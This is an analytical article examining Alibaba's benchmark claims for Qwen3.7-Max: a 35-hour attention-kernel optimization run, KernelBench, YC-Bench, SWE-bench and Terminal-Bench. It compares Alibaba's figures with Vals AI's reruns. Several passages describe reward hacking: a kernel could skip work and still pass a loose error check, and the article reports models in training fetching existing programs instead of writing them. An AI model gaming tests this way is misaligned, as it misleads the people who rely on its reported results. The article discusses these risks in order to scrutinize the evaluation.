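| Early version | 0.33x | 303 |
| After two hours | 2.58x | 39 |
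| By hour five | 5.37x | 19 |
| Over the next 20 hours | 6.85x to 8.50x | 15 to 12 |
| Hours 32 to 35 | 10.0x | 10 |

The model's first kernel took three times as long as the one it was supposed to improve. Within two hours it had a version more than twice as fast as SGLang's, and by hour five it had achieved about nine-tenths of the final reduction in running time. Over the remaining 30 hours, it reduced the running time from 19 microseconds to 10.

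Alibaba emphasized that the model was still finding meaningful improvements after more than 30 hours. The last redesign raised the speedup from 8.5x to 10x, cutting the kernel's running time by another 15%. That reduction is a small part of the original 100 microseconds, but it is worthwhile for a company that runs the kernel constantly on thousands of chips. The redesign came after a long period of slower progress, when it would have been easy to conclude that the kernel couldn't get any faster.

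### What "10.0 times as fast" means

Alibaba tested the kernel on several workloads and reported the geometric mean of the speedups. To calculate a geometric mean, you multiply the numbers together and take the root that matches how many there are. If a kernel were 5, 10 and 20 times as fast on three workloads, the geometric mean would be the cube root of 1,000, or 10x, while the ordinary average would be 11.7x.

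The geometric mean is the usual choice for ratios because it treats gains and losses evenly. If one workload runs twice as fast and another half as fast, the geometric mean of the speedups is 1, or no change overall, while the ordinary average is 1.25, which looks like an improvement.

Testing several workloads makes sense because the fastest design for one may be slow for another. When vLLM compared two ways of doing a calculation on AMD's chips, one was faster with a small or moderate number of simultaneous requests, and the other was faster only with many requests and long inputs. A single average doesn't show such differences. Speedups of 2, 10 and 50 have the same geometric mean as three speedups of 10, and Alibaba's post did not list the individual results.

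A geometric mean speedup of 10x also doesn't guarantee that the total running time falls to a tenth. Suppose the three workloads originally took 10, 20 and 100 microseconds, and the model made them 20, 10 and 5 times as fast. They would then take 0.5, 2 and 20 microseconds, so the total would fall from 130 to 22.5. That is a speedup of only 5.8x, because the longest workload improved the least.

### How other models did on the same task

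Alibaba gave the same job to its own Qwen3.6-Plus and three models from Chinese competitors, under what it called identical conditions.

| Model | Developer | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | 10.0x |
| GLM 5.1 | Z.ai | 7.3x |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 5.0x |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 3.3x |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Alibaba | 1.1x |

Qwen3.7-Max's kernel ran in about 27% less time than GLM 5.1's and half the time of Kimi K2.6's. The largest difference in the table is between the two Qwen models. Qwen3.6-Plus is only one generation older, though it is also a Plus model rather than a Max, and it barely improved on the code it was given. Alibaba did not report a result for any American model on this task.

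The models did not all work for the same length of time. A session ended when a model went five rounds in a row without making a tool call, replying only with text, such as a message that it had finished. The company took this as a sign that the model had concluded it could make no more progress. Alibaba wrote that some models stopped early this way, but did not name them in the text or say how long they worked.

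The final speedups therefore depend on how long each model kept working as well as on its skill. By hour five, Qwen3.7-Max had reached a 5.37x speedup, which was more than Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus achieved in their whole sessions but less than GLM 5.1's final result.

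## How much does the 35-hour run prove?

Alibaba Cloud concluded from the run that Qwen3.7-Max could keep to a strategy over more than a thousand tool calls "without losing context or regressing", and that it could write competitive code for a chip it had never encountered by learning from test results as it went. The run is evidence for both conclusions, but the tenfold speedup is a poor measure of how strong that evidence is, because it depends on the starting code as well as the model's work.

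### Ten times as fast as what?

Alibaba described the baseline in two ways. In the launch post, the Qwen team named SGLang's official Triton code. In its corporate announcement, Alibaba wrote that the new kernel had beaten "the chip manufacturer's official version" tenfold. The manufacturer is T-Head, an Alibaba subsidiary. A kernel that T-Head's engineers had tuned for their own chip would be much harder to beat than portable code from an open-source project.

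The launch post is the better source because it comes from the team that built the model and describes the test in far more detail. Both descriptions could be true if T-Head supplies SGLang's Triton code as its supported version for the M890, but Alibaba hasn't said so. Neither account compares the model's kernel with anything in SAIL, a software package T-Head launched to get the most out of its chips.

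Portable code can often be sped up easily on a new chip. Its block sizes may suit Nvidia's memory but not the M890's, the compiler may translate it less well for a chip few people have worked on, and the code may divide the work in a way that leaves cores idle. The speedups from fixing such problems multiply, so if three problems each halve the speed, fixing all three makes a kernel eight times as fast.

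The tenfold speedup suggests that SGLang's kernel ran badly on this chip. A memory-bound kernel can't finish before the chip has read all the keys and values once, so the model's version took at least that long. SGLang's took ten times as long, so on average it ran at no more than a tenth of the speed the hardware allowed. Alibaba could have reported how close the final kernel came to the hardware's limit, which would show how good it was regardless of the baseline.

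Gains are much smaller when people have already tuned the code. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, tried six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, each model could spend up to $10,000 per run, and the two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. Qwen3.7-Max had a different task, and its much larger gain probably doesn't mean it is hundreds of times better at optimizing code.

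The results of the other models on Alibaba's task are more informative, because they all started from the same kernel. GLM 5.1 reached a 7.3x speedup and Kimi K2.6 reached 5.0x, so several models could achieve a large part of the gain. Qwen3.7-Max's kernel was 1.37 times as fast as GLM 5.1's, which is a fairer measure of its lead than 10x. But Qwen3.6-Plus reached only 1.1x, so not every model could make such gains. Alibaba mentioned no repeated attempts. If each model had only one, luck could explain the gap between Qwen3.7-Max and GLM 5.1, but hardly the ninefold gap between Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.6-Plus.

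The M890 chip was new to the model, but speeding up attention is a well-studied problem. SGLang's code ran on the M890, so the model had a working example of attention on that chip from the start, and programmers have published a great deal about speeding up attention on other chips. The model had to find out which of the known methods worked on the M890 and with what settings. This is a useful skill and much of what a human engineer would do in the same position, but it requires less originality than inventing a new method.

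### A faster kernel and a faster model

Some reports greatly overstated the result. TechNode wrote that, by Alibaba's account, the process had "improved inference speed by roughly 10x". Inference means running a trained model, and the Qwen team claimed the speedup only for the attention kernel, which is one part of that work.

Suppose a model takes 100 milliseconds to check a set of guessed tokens and spends 30 of them in this kernel. A kernel ten times as fast needs 3 milliseconds, but the other 70 stay as they were. The total falls to 73, so the model as a whole runs 100/73, or about 1.37, times as fast. The general rule is Amdahl's law:

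overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the improved part's share of the original running time, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

| Kernel's share of the running time | Overall speedup with a 10x kernel | Limit with an infinitely fast kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10x | 1.11x |
| 30% | 1.37x | 1.43x |
| 60% | 2.17x | 2.50x |
| 90% | 5.26x | 10.0x |

The kernel's share of the work per token grows with the length of the history, because attention has to read the whole cache while most of the other work stays the same. Agents on long tasks therefore benefit more from a faster kernel than people asking short questions. Alibaba did not publish the kernel's share or the speed of a complete model using it.

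By the same law, if the kernel takes up 30% of the model's running time, the version from hour five (5.37x) would make the whole model 1.32 times as fast, GLM 5.1's kernel 1.35 times and the final version 1.37 times. The last 30 hours of work would thus save about another 3% of the total running time, which customers would hardly notice.

### One run with an automatic score

*Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* noted that the claim rested on an internal test that independent benchmarks had not validated. Alibaba Cloud's post describes one run of Qwen3.7-Max and includes neither the finished kernel nor a record of the tool calls. Repeating the whole run would take a day and a half on an M890, but anyone with the kernel, the evaluation script and access to the chip could measure the speedup in minutes.

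The number of attempts matters because a developer can choose which one to publish. If a model has a probability p of reaching some result, the chance that at least one of n attempts reaches it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that reaches 10x in 30% of attempts has a 76% chance of reaching it at least once in four. There is no sign that Alibaba picked the best of several runs, but Alibaba didn't rule this out.

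How much the run proves also depends on how strict the evaluation script was. The model had the script in its workspace and could read its exact requirements, which makes reward hacking easier. In earlier work on KernelBench, a public set of kernel-writing problems, *The FM Agent* (2025) describes tightening the permitted numerical error from 0.01 to 0.0001. It also raised the number of untimed warm-up runs from 1 to 32 and of timed runs from 10 to 128, which makes the timings steadier.

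The permitted error matters especially for attention, because attention averages over many values. If the test values are random numbers centered on zero, an average over 32,000 of them is very close to zero. A kernel that skipped a few percent of the prefix could then stay within 0.01 of the correct answer while doing less work. Alibaba did not publish the error limit it used, and it mentioned no separate check for hacking in this run. It did say the model fixed correctness bugs, so the script must have caught some wrong answers. The gradual progress over many hours also looks more like real optimization than a trick, which would more likely produce one sudden jump.

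Even if the result is sound, this kind of task suits long runs unusually well. The agent can keep its best kernel on file and discard every attempt that is wrong or slower, so a mistake wastes only a few minutes. If one evaluation in 50 brought an improvement, 432 evaluations would yield eight or nine. By contrast, if a job had 432 steps that all had to be right, with no way to check them along the way, an agent that got each step right 98% of the time would complete the job about once in 6,000 attempts. Alibaba's phrase "without regressing" is therefore a weaker claim than it sounds, because saving the best kernel and timing each new one prevents most regressions.

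Tasks like this are also well suited to training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that programming and mathematics are natural targets for reinforcement learning because developers can check the results automatically, and that progress may be slower where checking is harder. METR's tests in November 2026 included some tasks that are harder to check. In one, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

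The kernel task was easier than most in its field. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running and serving models. Alibaba's kernel is a small piece of such code that came with a ready-made test. The run is most useful as evidence about similar jobs, where a program already works and a computer can measure each improvement.

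### Running time and time horizon

The 35-hour figure is how long the model ran, which is different from its time horizon, METR's measure of how difficult a task a model can handle. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that this is not the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

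METR measures a model's time horizon by first paying skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and timing them. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. To put Alibaba's kernel task on this scale, we would need to know how long a skilled engineer takes to get the same speedup and how often the model succeeds. Alibaba gave neither number. The 35 hours also include time spent compiling and testing, and a slower model would take longer to do the same work.

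*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, presents evidence that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reported that METR added tasks it estimated would take people far longer than the original ones.

Claude Opus 4.6, the American model that Alibaba most often measured itself against, is a useful comparison for the time of Alibaba's run. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its time horizon as about 12 hours, but this doesn't make it a weaker agent than Qwen3.7-Max, which ran for 35 hours. The 95% confidence interval is 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few very long tasks and had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that took eight hours or more, as METR (2026)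 acknowledged. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler calculated that a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would barely change how fast they double.

METR's list of updates has no figure for Qwen3.7-Max. The list shows that METR added some Qwen models in June 2025 but no other Qwen models up to 8 May 2026, less than two weeks before Alibaba announced Qwen3.7-Max. METR also warns that it skips some notable releases, so a model's absence doesn't mean it is poor.

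Other people have reported runs of similar length. Andrej Karpathy's agent, for example, worked for two days. METR limited its speedrun agents by money instead of time, and the apparent improvements from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise, which shows why someone has to check the gains afterwards. In both cases, as in Alibaba's, the agent could measure whether each change had helped. The length of Alibaba's run was therefore less unusual than its use of an undocumented chip and its large improvement as late as hour 32.

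### KernelBench: 50 problems on a familiar chip

One kernel can't show how often a model succeeds, so Alibaba also reported results on KernelBench. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can replace 250 pieces of AI code, written in the widely used PyTorch library, with faster kernels that give the same results. Level 1 problems are single operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Level 2 problems have several operations to merge into one kernel, and Level 3 problems are complete neural networks (*STARK*, 2025).

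Alibaba used the 50 problems of Level 3. The model worked on each in a sealed-off environment with one Nvidia H100. It could make up to 500 tool calls, and the session ended early after 100 turns without improvement. On the internet, the model could access only Nvidia's official documentation and CUTLASS, Nvidia's library of building blocks for kernels.

The two headline numbers have different baselines. The median speedup of 1.98x is relative to PyTorch's "eager" mode, which runs operations one at a time. The 96% is the share of problems on which the model beat torch.compile, a tool that speeds up PyTorch code automatically. If a network takes 10 milliseconds in eager mode and 6 after automatic compilation, a kernel that takes 5.05 milliseconds is 1.98 times as fast as eager mode but only 1.19 times as fast as the compiled version. A 1% lead over torch.compile counts as a win, and Alibaba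 did not say how large the typical lead was.

| Model | Faster than torch.compile | Problems out of 50 | Speedup on the 35-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 49 | Not reported |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 96% | 48 | 10.0x |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80% | 40 | 5.0x |
| GLM 5.1 | 78% | 39 | 7.3x |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54% | 27 | 3.3x |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 48% | 24 | 1.1x |

Claude Opus 4.6 beat Qwen3.7-Max by one problem, too small a gap to rank one above the other. Qwen3.7-Max led the other Chinese models by at least eight. The models with results on both tests finished in the same order as on the 35-hour task, except that Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1 swapped places. This is the best support for Alibaba's claim, because a lucky run on one kernel would not make a model good at 50 others. The results also suggest that Opus 4.6 might have done about as well as Qwen3.7-Max on the attention kernel, though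 Alibaba reported no result for it there.

*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) cites several studies that found KernelBench's correctness tests too weak, so some incorrect kernels may pass. It also found that models rarely beat automatic compilation where arithmetic was the bottleneck, and did better at merging operations that were limited by memory. A 96% win rate is hard to reconcile with those results, though it may be partly explained by Alibaba giving its agents many attempts and counting even the smallest wins. Alibaba did use GPT-5.4 to look for cheating and Nvidia's tools to time the kernels, which makes its results more credible than a score from the original tests alone.

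### YC-Bench: a simulated year in business

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) covers a different side of long tasks, in which a bad decision can do damage for months. It puts a model in charge of a simulated startup with $200,000, eight employees and six clients. The model chooses contracts, assigns employees and advances the clock until a year has passed or the money runs out. About a third of the clients are traps. They offer attractive pay, but once the model accepts a contract, the work at least triples and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet.

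The model sees only its last 20 turns, so it has to write down anything it will need later. In the original study, keeping such notes was the strongest predictor of success. Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times per run and listed the clients to avoid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a rule to take one task at a time but accepted four on the next turn. Each contract completed for a reliable client reduces the work on that client's later contracts, by up to half.

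Alibaba reported that Qwen3.7-Max completed 237 contracts and earned $2.08 million in revenue, compared with $1.05 million for Qwen3.6-Plus and $352,000 for Qwen3.5-Plus. It said the model identified and blacklisted bad clients, concentrated on reliable ones and recovered from mid-year crises. The same behaviors distinguished the best models in the original study, so the result fits Alibaba's claim about long-term planning.

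Alibaba's $2.08 million is revenue, so it isn't directly comparable with the $1.27 million that Opus 4.6 averaged in the original study, the highest of 12 models. He and colleagues scored the money left at the end, after wages. Based on the benchmark's salary ranges, eight employees cost very roughly $560,000 a year before raises, and each completed contract raises the pay of everyone who worked on it by about 1%. Over 237 contracts, wages would be roughly $0.9 million if half the staff worked on each, or $1.2 million if everyone did. Qwen3.7-Max would then have finished with $1.1 million to $1.4 million, about the same as Opus 4.6.

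This assumes that Alibaba used "revenue" in the ordinary sense. He et al. label the final balance "Final Revenue" at one point, and if Alibaba did the same, Qwen3.7-Max was far ahead. The figure for Qwen3.5-Plus makes that second reading unlikely. Revenue of $352,000 plus the starting money would barely cover a year's wages, and in the original study a Qwen3.5 model went bankrupt in two of its three runs.

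Results also vary a lot from run to run. One of Opus 4.6's three runs ended with $750,000, so the other two must have averaged about $1.5 million. That twofold difference is as large as the one between Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.6-Plus, and Alibaba did not say how many runs its figures came from. Qwen3.7-Max's training may also have raised its score. Alibaba presented the result directly after describing the survival games used in training. Practice on similar games is a legitimate way to improve, but it makes a high score in another business game weaker evidence of how the model would handle a real company.

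YC-Bench is also much simpler than a business. The model can't hire or fire anyone, the bad clients are the only surprise, and all the important quantities are given as exact numbers. Opus 4.6 took only 70 minutes on average to run a simulated year. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) describes a harder simulation of 500 days, with unreliable information and a changing market. The models of mid-2026 still struggled there to plan ahead, gather information and adapt at the same time.

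## How did it score on Alibaba's coding and agent benchmarks?

Alibaba published many results with Qwen3.7-Max besides KernelBench and YC-Bench, mostly from coding and tool-use tests that many developers run. By Alibaba's figures, the model scored about the same on these tests as Claude Opus 4.6 and slightly higher than the best other Chinese models. The testing firm Vals AI later ran two of the coding tests itself. Qwen3.7-Max again finished ahead of its Chinese rivals on one, but on the other it scored far lower than Alibaba had reported and finished behind all of them.

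### What the tests ask of a model

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems that people reported on GitHub in Python programs. The model gets the report and the program's code, and passes if the program's tests succeed after its change. For example, a user might report that a website rejects 29 February as a date of birth. The model would have to find the code that checks dates and correct it without breaking anything else. People reviewed every task to make sure the description was clear and the problem solvable, according to SWE-bench, the project behind the test.

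Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) groups the benchmark's 500 repair tasks by how long they take, and 455 take less than an hour. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do on jobs as long as the 35-hour run.

SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, has the same format but larger tasks, which often involve several files. A task might be to let an online shop accept a second currency, which affects the prices, the checkout and the receipts.

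Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), which covers a corrected version of the test, describes a task in which the model must train a small text classifier on a folder of Yelp reviews. The model gets credit only if the finished file is smaller than 150 megabytes and correctly classifies at least 62% of a hidden set of reviews.

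MCP-Atlas tests whether a model can use outside tools through MCP. For example, the model might have to find a customer's address in a database, look up the distance to the nearest warehouse on a map service and work out the delivery charge.

NL2Repo tests whether a model can write an entire program from a written description, according to CodingFleet, which sells access to AI models. For example, the model might start with an empty folder and several pages describing a program that converts calendar files. It would have to decide which files the program needs, write them all and make them work together.

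### Alibaba's scores

The table combines scores from Alibaba Cloud's launch post with figures from the same comparison as reported in The Decoder, CodingFleet and Digital Applied's *Qwen 3.7 Max* (2026). "Max" after a rival's name means its highest reasoning setting. Dashes mark scores missing from all of these sources.

| Test | Qwen3.7-Max | Claude Opus 4.6 Max | DeepSeek V4 Pro Max | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2.6 |
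|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.4 | 80.8 | 80.6 | – | – |
| SWE-bench Pro | 60.6 | 57.3 | – | – | 59.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 69.7 | 65.4 | 67.9 | – | 66.7 |
| MCP-Atlas | 76.4 | 75.8 | – | – | – |
| MCP-Mark | 60.8 | – | – | 57.5 | – |
| NL2Repo | 47.2 | 47.6 | 35.5 | – | 42.8 |
| ClawEval | 65.2 | 70.4 | – | – | – |

MCP-Mark is another test of tool use through MCP, and ClawEval tests models as personal assistants. Opus 4.6 led by 5.2 points on ClawEval, but only by 0.4 on SWE-bench Verified and NL2Repo. It also led on CoWorkBench, with 68.2, according to The Decoder. Qwen3.7-Max led Opus 4.6 most clearly on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Pro. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was close behind Qwen3.7-Max on Terminal-Bench but almost 12 points behind on NL2Repo.

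Alibaba also reported narrow leads on several reasoning tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Qwen3.7-Max scored 92.4 and Opus 4.6 scored 91.3, a difference of about two questions. Qwen3.7-Max also led Opus 4.6 by about a point on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of expert questions (41.4 to 40), and on the February 2026 problems of the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (97.1 to 96.2). Its lead was larger on Apex, a set of very hard math problems, where it scored 44.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 38.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was not in Alibaba's comparison, scored 93.6 on GPQA Diamond, according to Digital Applied.

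### When is a gap large enough to matter?

On SWE-bench Verified, 80.4% means that Qwen3.7-Max solved 402 tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 403 and Opus 4.6 solved 404. The 500 tasks are only a sample of the bugs that programmers deal with, and another 500 would give somewhat different scores. The usual estimate of this sampling error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.804 × 0.196/500) ≈ 0.018

where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. That is 1.8 percentage points, more than four times the gap between Qwen3.7-Max and Opus 4.6.

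Some of this error cancels out when two models do the same tasks, because an easy set helps both. Only the tasks that one model solved and the other failed affect the gap. Suppose there were 60 of these, and Opus 4.6 solved 31 and Qwen3.7-Max 29. If a coin flip had decided each one, the gap would typically be about eight tasks, so we can't tell from a lead of two which model is better.

Terminal-Bench has far fewer tasks, so its sampling error is larger, at about 4.9 points. Qwen3.7-Max's 4.3-point lead over Opus 4.6 equals about four tasks, and its lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro equals fewer than two. Alibaba averaged five runs, which reduces random variation between runs but not the error from having so few tasks.

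The 3.3-point lead over Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro is somewhat stronger evidence. If Alibaba used the full public set of 731 tasks, the lead is about 24 tasks, which is harder to attribute to chance. How much the lead shows about the models also depends on how Alibaba ran the test.

### How Alibaba ran the tests

Alibaba ran both SWE-bench tests with an internal harness that had a command line and file-editing tools. The choice of harness can change a score more than the choice of model. In Vals AI's runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 57.3% with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, and 76.4% with Terminus 2, the harness Alibaba used for Terminal-Bench.

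Alibaba probably didn't run Opus 4.6 in its own harness on SWE-bench Verified. There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* records that Anthropic had published the same score of 80.8 in February, so Alibaba seems to have copied it. If so, the near tie is between Qwen3.7-Max in a harness Alibaba chose and Opus 4.6 in one Anthropic chose.

Developers haven't always used the same tasks either. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, and Epoch AI leaves out 16 that don't run reliably on its computers. In the extreme case, removing those 16 would raise a model's score from 80.4% to 83.1%, if it had solved 402 of the 500 and failed all 16. Epoch AI expects the real effect of its changes to be negligible, but a difference of two tasks is also very small.

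On SWE-bench Pro, Alibaba corrected tasks that it considered faulty and ran every model in the comparison on the new version. This is fairer than mixing published scores, but it means Qwen3.7-Max's 60.6 isn't directly comparable with scores on the original tasks. The launch post doesn't list the corrections. Scale AI runs the original tasks with a standard harness. In its June ranking, which Wombatech reproduces, GPT-5.4 was first with 59.1 and Opus 4.6 scored 51.9, compared with 57.3 in Alibaba's test. A score of 60.6 would have topped that list, but Opus 4.6's higher score in Alibaba's test suggests that Alibaba's conditions were easier.

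On Terminal-Bench, Alibaba gave the model up to five hours per task and a computer with 12 processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory. Such generous limits help a model that works slowly or tries a method that needs a lot of computing. A long limit can also make a test fairer. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that eight tasks had too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish consistently.

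That announcement, published on 6 May, two weeks before Alibaba's, introduced version 2.1, which fixed 28 of the 89 tasks. Nine tasks had broken because outside software or websites had changed. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests. One called for a database query in PostgreSQL, but its test required Spark SQL. The fixes raised the score of Opus 4.6 in Claude Code by 12.1 points. Alibaba may have finished its runs before version 2.1 appeared, but a 4.3-point lead on version 2.0 is a weak basis for ranking two models when the fixes could move a score by almost three times as much.

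Alibaba took more care with NL2Repo. The programs that the test describes may already exist online, so a model could download one and submit it. Alibaba ran the test in Claude Code and blocked commands that would fetch the program, including "pip install" and "git clone". The Qwen team had found models taking similar shortcuts in training.

### Tests and judges of Alibaba's choosing

Several of the tests in the launch post were Alibaba's own. The Decoder names four from the Qwen team: QwenWebDev for web pages, QwenClawBench and CoWorkBench for agent work, and QwenWorldBench for predicting what would happen in a terminal, an app or a website. A model that predicts this well could replace the real terminal, app or website in training.

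A company that writes its own test can choose the kinds of task its model has practiced, even if it keeps the exact tasks out of training. Alibaba published QwenClawBench, so outsiders can run it, but in June LLM Stats (2026) listed only one result for it, which Alibaba had reported for Qwen3.7-Plus. Alibaba describes QwenWebDev, CoWorkBench and QwenWorldBench as internal. Still, Opus 4.6 came out ahead on CoWorkBench in Alibaba's main results, and the company probably wouldn't have published that if it had built the test just to win.

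Some tests also relied on other models to grade the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged MCP-Atlas, where Qwen3.7-Max beat Opus 4.6 by 0.6 points, a lead small enough that a slightly stricter or more lenient judge could reverse it. For VITA-Bench, another agent test, Alibaba used Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the official judge models were no longer available, so the new scores may not be comparable with older ones. On QwenWebDev, a model that can read images judged the finished pages.

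SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench check code with automatic tests, which don't depend on a judge's taste. Some of the tests may be faulty, but they are the same for every model. That makes Alibaba's results on them more useful than its scores on the Qwen team's own benchmarks.

### Why compare it with Claude Opus 4.6?

Opus 4.6 was no longer Anthropic's best model when Alibaba announced Qwen3.7-Max on 20 May. On 16 April, Anthropic had reported a SWE-bench Verified score of 87.6 for Opus 4.7, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 a week later. Qwen3.7-Max's 80.4 is 7.2 points below Opus 4.7's score, a difference of 36 tasks. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, though each company again chose its own harness.

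A comparison with GPT-5.5 would have been more mixed. CodingFleet lists GPT-5.5 at 58.6 on SWE-bench Pro and 75.3 on MCP-Atlas, both slightly below Qwen3.7-Max, although the SWE-bench Pro score doesn't include Alibaba's corrections. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, CodingFleet lists GPT-5.5 at 78.2, which is 8.5 points above Qwen3.7-Max.

Alibaba did not explain its choice. It may have started testing before the newer models came out, and running a rival through dozens of tests takes time and money. Digital Applied wrote in late May that scores for Opus 4.7 were not yet widely available for the agent coding tests on which Qwen3.7-Max led. But Opus 4.7's 87.6 on SWE-bench Verified had been public for more than a month, and Alibaba could have copied it, as it seems to have done with the 80.8. Leaving it out made Qwen3.7-Max look level with Anthropic's best model on this test when it was clearly behind.

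The comparison was soon out of date because Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May. CodingFleet lists that model at 88.6 on SWE-bench Verified, 69.2 on SWE-bench Pro and 82.2 on MCP-Atlas, each at least 5.8 points above Qwen3.7-Max's score.

### What Vals AI found

Vals AI runs every model through the same tests, so its results are better for comparing models than different companies' own claims. For SWE-bench Verified, it used mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness that gives the model only a command line. For Terminal-Bench, it used the corrected version 2.1 with the Terminus 2 harness.

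The table lists its results beside the developers' published scores. The published score for Qwen3.6-Plus is Alibaba's own, as listed in Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified*. Vals AI lists the DeepSeek model as "DeepSeek V4", which is presumably the Pro version.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, published | SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI | Terminal-Bench 2.1, Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | – | 82.6 | 76.4 |
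| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6 | 82.0 | 68.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8 | 78.2 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 | 80.6 | 77.4 | 50.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | – | 76.4 | 56.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | – | 76.2 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 78.8 | 73.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 80.4 | 68.8 | 61.1 |

On Terminal-Bench, Vals AI's results support Alibaba's claim to have the strongest Chinese model of the four. Qwen3.7-Max scored 4.1 points higher than GLM-5.1 and 10.9 higher than DeepSeek V4. Its score on version 2.1 was 8.6 points below the one Alibaba reported for version 2.0, even though the fixes in 2.1 raised most scores. Vals AI used the test's usual time limits, so Alibaba's five-hour limit may account for part of the difference. Slower models are more likely to run out of time, and Qwen3.7-Max averaged nearly 16 minutes per task, compared with about seven for GPT-5.5. The usual limits may also have lowered the score of DeepSeek V4,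 which was even slower.

The SWE-bench result is much worse for Alibaba. Qwen3.7-Max scored 68.8, which is 11.6 points (58 tasks) below the company's figure. The other models' scores in the table fell by 2.6 to 5.6 points. A simpler harness might explain those smaller drops, but not why Qwen3.7-Max's score fell at least twice as much.

Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap between Vals AI's score and Alibaba's. Vals AI's *Qwen 3.7 Max* (2026) gives an error of 2.07 points for its score, which is the sampling error you would expect from a single pass through 500 tasks. The gap is more than five times that error.

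The settings differed. Vals AI set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to 0.7, while Alibaba used 1.0. Alibaba's harness had special tools for editing files. Alibaba also added a marker at each turn that let the model decide whether to reason at length, and Vals AI doesn't mention one. But Vals AI kept the model's earlier reasoning in its input, as Alibaba recommends for agents.

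The results suggest that the model had trouble with this particular setup. It solved 82% of the tasks that take less than 15 minutes, while the older Qwen3.6-Plus solved 86%. Yet on Terminal-Bench, which also tests command-line work, Qwen3.7-Max beat Qwen3.6-Plus by almost eight points. It would be odd for a model to get better at difficult command-line work and worse at easy repairs unless the harness or settings interfered. Vals AI did not publish a cause, but the model might, for example, have made more formatting mistakes in its replies or stopped before submitting a change.

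If the setup caused the low score, Alibaba's 80.4 may accurately reflect what the model could do under good conditions. But that would also weaken Alibaba's claim that the model works consistently in any harness, because its score with a widely used and very simple harness was below the previous generation's.

Vals AI's results also need some caution. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which came out months after Qwen3.7-Max, scored only 57.7 on Vals AI's Terminal-Bench run, which seems unlikely to reflect the model's ability. A single outside run can go wrong for technical reasons. Rerunning SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent and Alibaba's settings would show how much of the 11.6-point gap came from the settings. Until someone does that, the safest reading is that Qwen3.7-Max was a strong Chinese model for command-line work, and that its near tie with Opus 4.6 at fixing bugs depended on Alibaba's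 setup.

### Can these tests still separate models?

By late 2026, SWE-bench Verified could no longer rank the best models. On 1 September, Claude Opus 5 led Vals AI's list with 97.0%, followed by an August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%. First and third place were only four tasks apart. Ten models had scored at least 92%, and Vals AI stopped adding new ones because the scores were bunched near the top.

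The test can still show large differences below the top scores. Qwen3.8-Max scored 85.6% in the same harness, 16.8 points more than Qwen3.7-Max. But Qwen3.8 27B, a much smaller model, scored 86.0%, even though it did worse than Qwen3.7-Max on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (58.4% against 61.1%). A model can therefore become very good at small Python repairs without improving as much at other work.

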